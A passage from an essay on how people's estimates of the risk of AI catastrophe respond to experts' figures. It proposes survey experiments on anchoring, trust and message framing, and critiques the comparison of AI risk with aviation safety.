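An experimenter could vary the number and its source while keeping the rest of the message the same. One group would read that AI researchers' median estimate is 5%, a second that their mean estimate is 16%, and a third that AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, with no figure. A fourth group would get 5% from an uninformative source, such as a random draw they watch on screen, and say whether the true chance is higher or lower. A fifth group would read nothing. The first two messages are both true, so the experimenter would not need to deceive anyone.

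The table shows what would happen to someone who starts at 24% with a weight of 0.2, leaving aside any effect of the words around the number:

| Explanation | Researchers, 5% | Researchers, 16% | Researchers, no number | Random draw, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 20.2% | 22.4% | 24% | 20.2% |
| Learning from researchers | 20.2% | 22.4% | Depends on what they expected | 24% |
| Ignoring distrusted researchers | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
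| Chance alone in the original poll | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The last two rows look the same, but the experimenter could tell them apart by measuring trust in AI researchers beforehand. If distrust matters, people who trust researchers should still respond to the figure. Real people may do several of these things at once. If the random draw lowered estimates by one point and the researchers' figure lowered them by four, anchoring would account for about a quarter of the fall.

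Another useful experiment would credit the same number to different experts. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 15 specialists in existential risk had a median of 4.75%, which rounds to the researchers' 5%. An experimenter could tell some participants what AI researchers think and others what these specialists think, then compare how much weight they give the estimate.

All participants should answer in a text box, because a slider adds noise and a range can hide or exaggerate a small change. With the same guess of ten points for the standard deviation of changes, reliably detecting the 2.2-point difference between the 5% and 16% messages would take about 325 people in each group, seven times as many as read each argument in the AI Impacts poll.

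### Whether a lower number means less concern

A person can lower their estimate of the risk and still become more worried. Someone who first says 24% may be guessing, and may never have thought about the question before. If they then learn that the people who build AI put the chance at 5%, they could settle on 10% and take the risk seriously for the first time. The AI Impacts poll had no question about how worried people were, so it can't show whether this happened.

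People's confidence in an estimate can also change even when the estimate doesn't. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares asked people how sure they were of their answer. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence also tended to rise among people whose risk estimate had not changed. If an expert's figure makes people surer of a lower estimate, the effect on their concern is hard to predict.

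Australians seem to take small chances of catastrophe seriously when the chances are stated explicitly. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports a survey of 933 people, in which 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. An American whose estimate drops from 24% to 20% after reading the experts' figure still puts the risk far above the 1% that half of these Australians found unacceptable.

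But these answers don't show that people respond to the size of the number. Perhaps just as many would have supported the delay if it had cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, or from 24% to 2.4%. Noetel could have tested this by giving different figures to different respondents. If support stayed at about 80% whatever the figure, it would hardly matter whether campaigners quoted the median or the mean.

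### Comparing AI with aviation

Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who also worked on the MIT survey, uses a comparison to make small probabilities seem large. In the same survey, 94% of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than that by expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. The lower figure equals about 600,000 deaths a year, or five full Dreamliners crashing every day.

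The 30,000 figure roughly follows from the familiar 5%. A 5% chance that eight billion people die within 75 years equals an average of 5.3 million deaths a year, about 36,000 times the 150 from aviation. This calculation assumes that everyone dies, but the 2023 survey also counted disempowerment that people might survive.

The ratio also depends on what one compares. Noetel gives the risk of dying on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million. Someone who takes two flights a year for 75 years therefore has about a 1-in-200,000 chance of dying in a crash. A 5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is still 10,000 times as large.

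The image of daily crashes is more open to objection. Five crashes a day would be certain and visible, while a 5% risk of catastrophe leaves a 95% chance of no catastrophe. The two can have the same expected number of deaths and still feel very different. A reader horrified by the crashes may be reacting to their certainty.

The comparison doesn't seem to have been tested as a message. Noetel asked people what standard of safety they expected but doesn't report showing some of them the comparison and others the bare percentage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar comparison with other industries, saying that most established risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". It doesn't report testing that wording on the public either.

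The aviation comparison could backfire. In the study by Karger and colleagues, people who saw the odds of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, gave far lower estimates of AI risk. If people see the 1-in-30-million chance of dying on a flight before they give their own estimate, they may similarly decide that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in millions. If they see it next to the experts' 5%, the contrast may make 5% look huge.

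An experiment could randomly assign people to read the experts' 5% estimate alone, the estimate with the aviation comparison, the odds of a fatal flight alone, or nothing. It would need to measure worry as well as probability estimates, because a successful comparison might leave people's estimates at 5% and change only how worried they feel.
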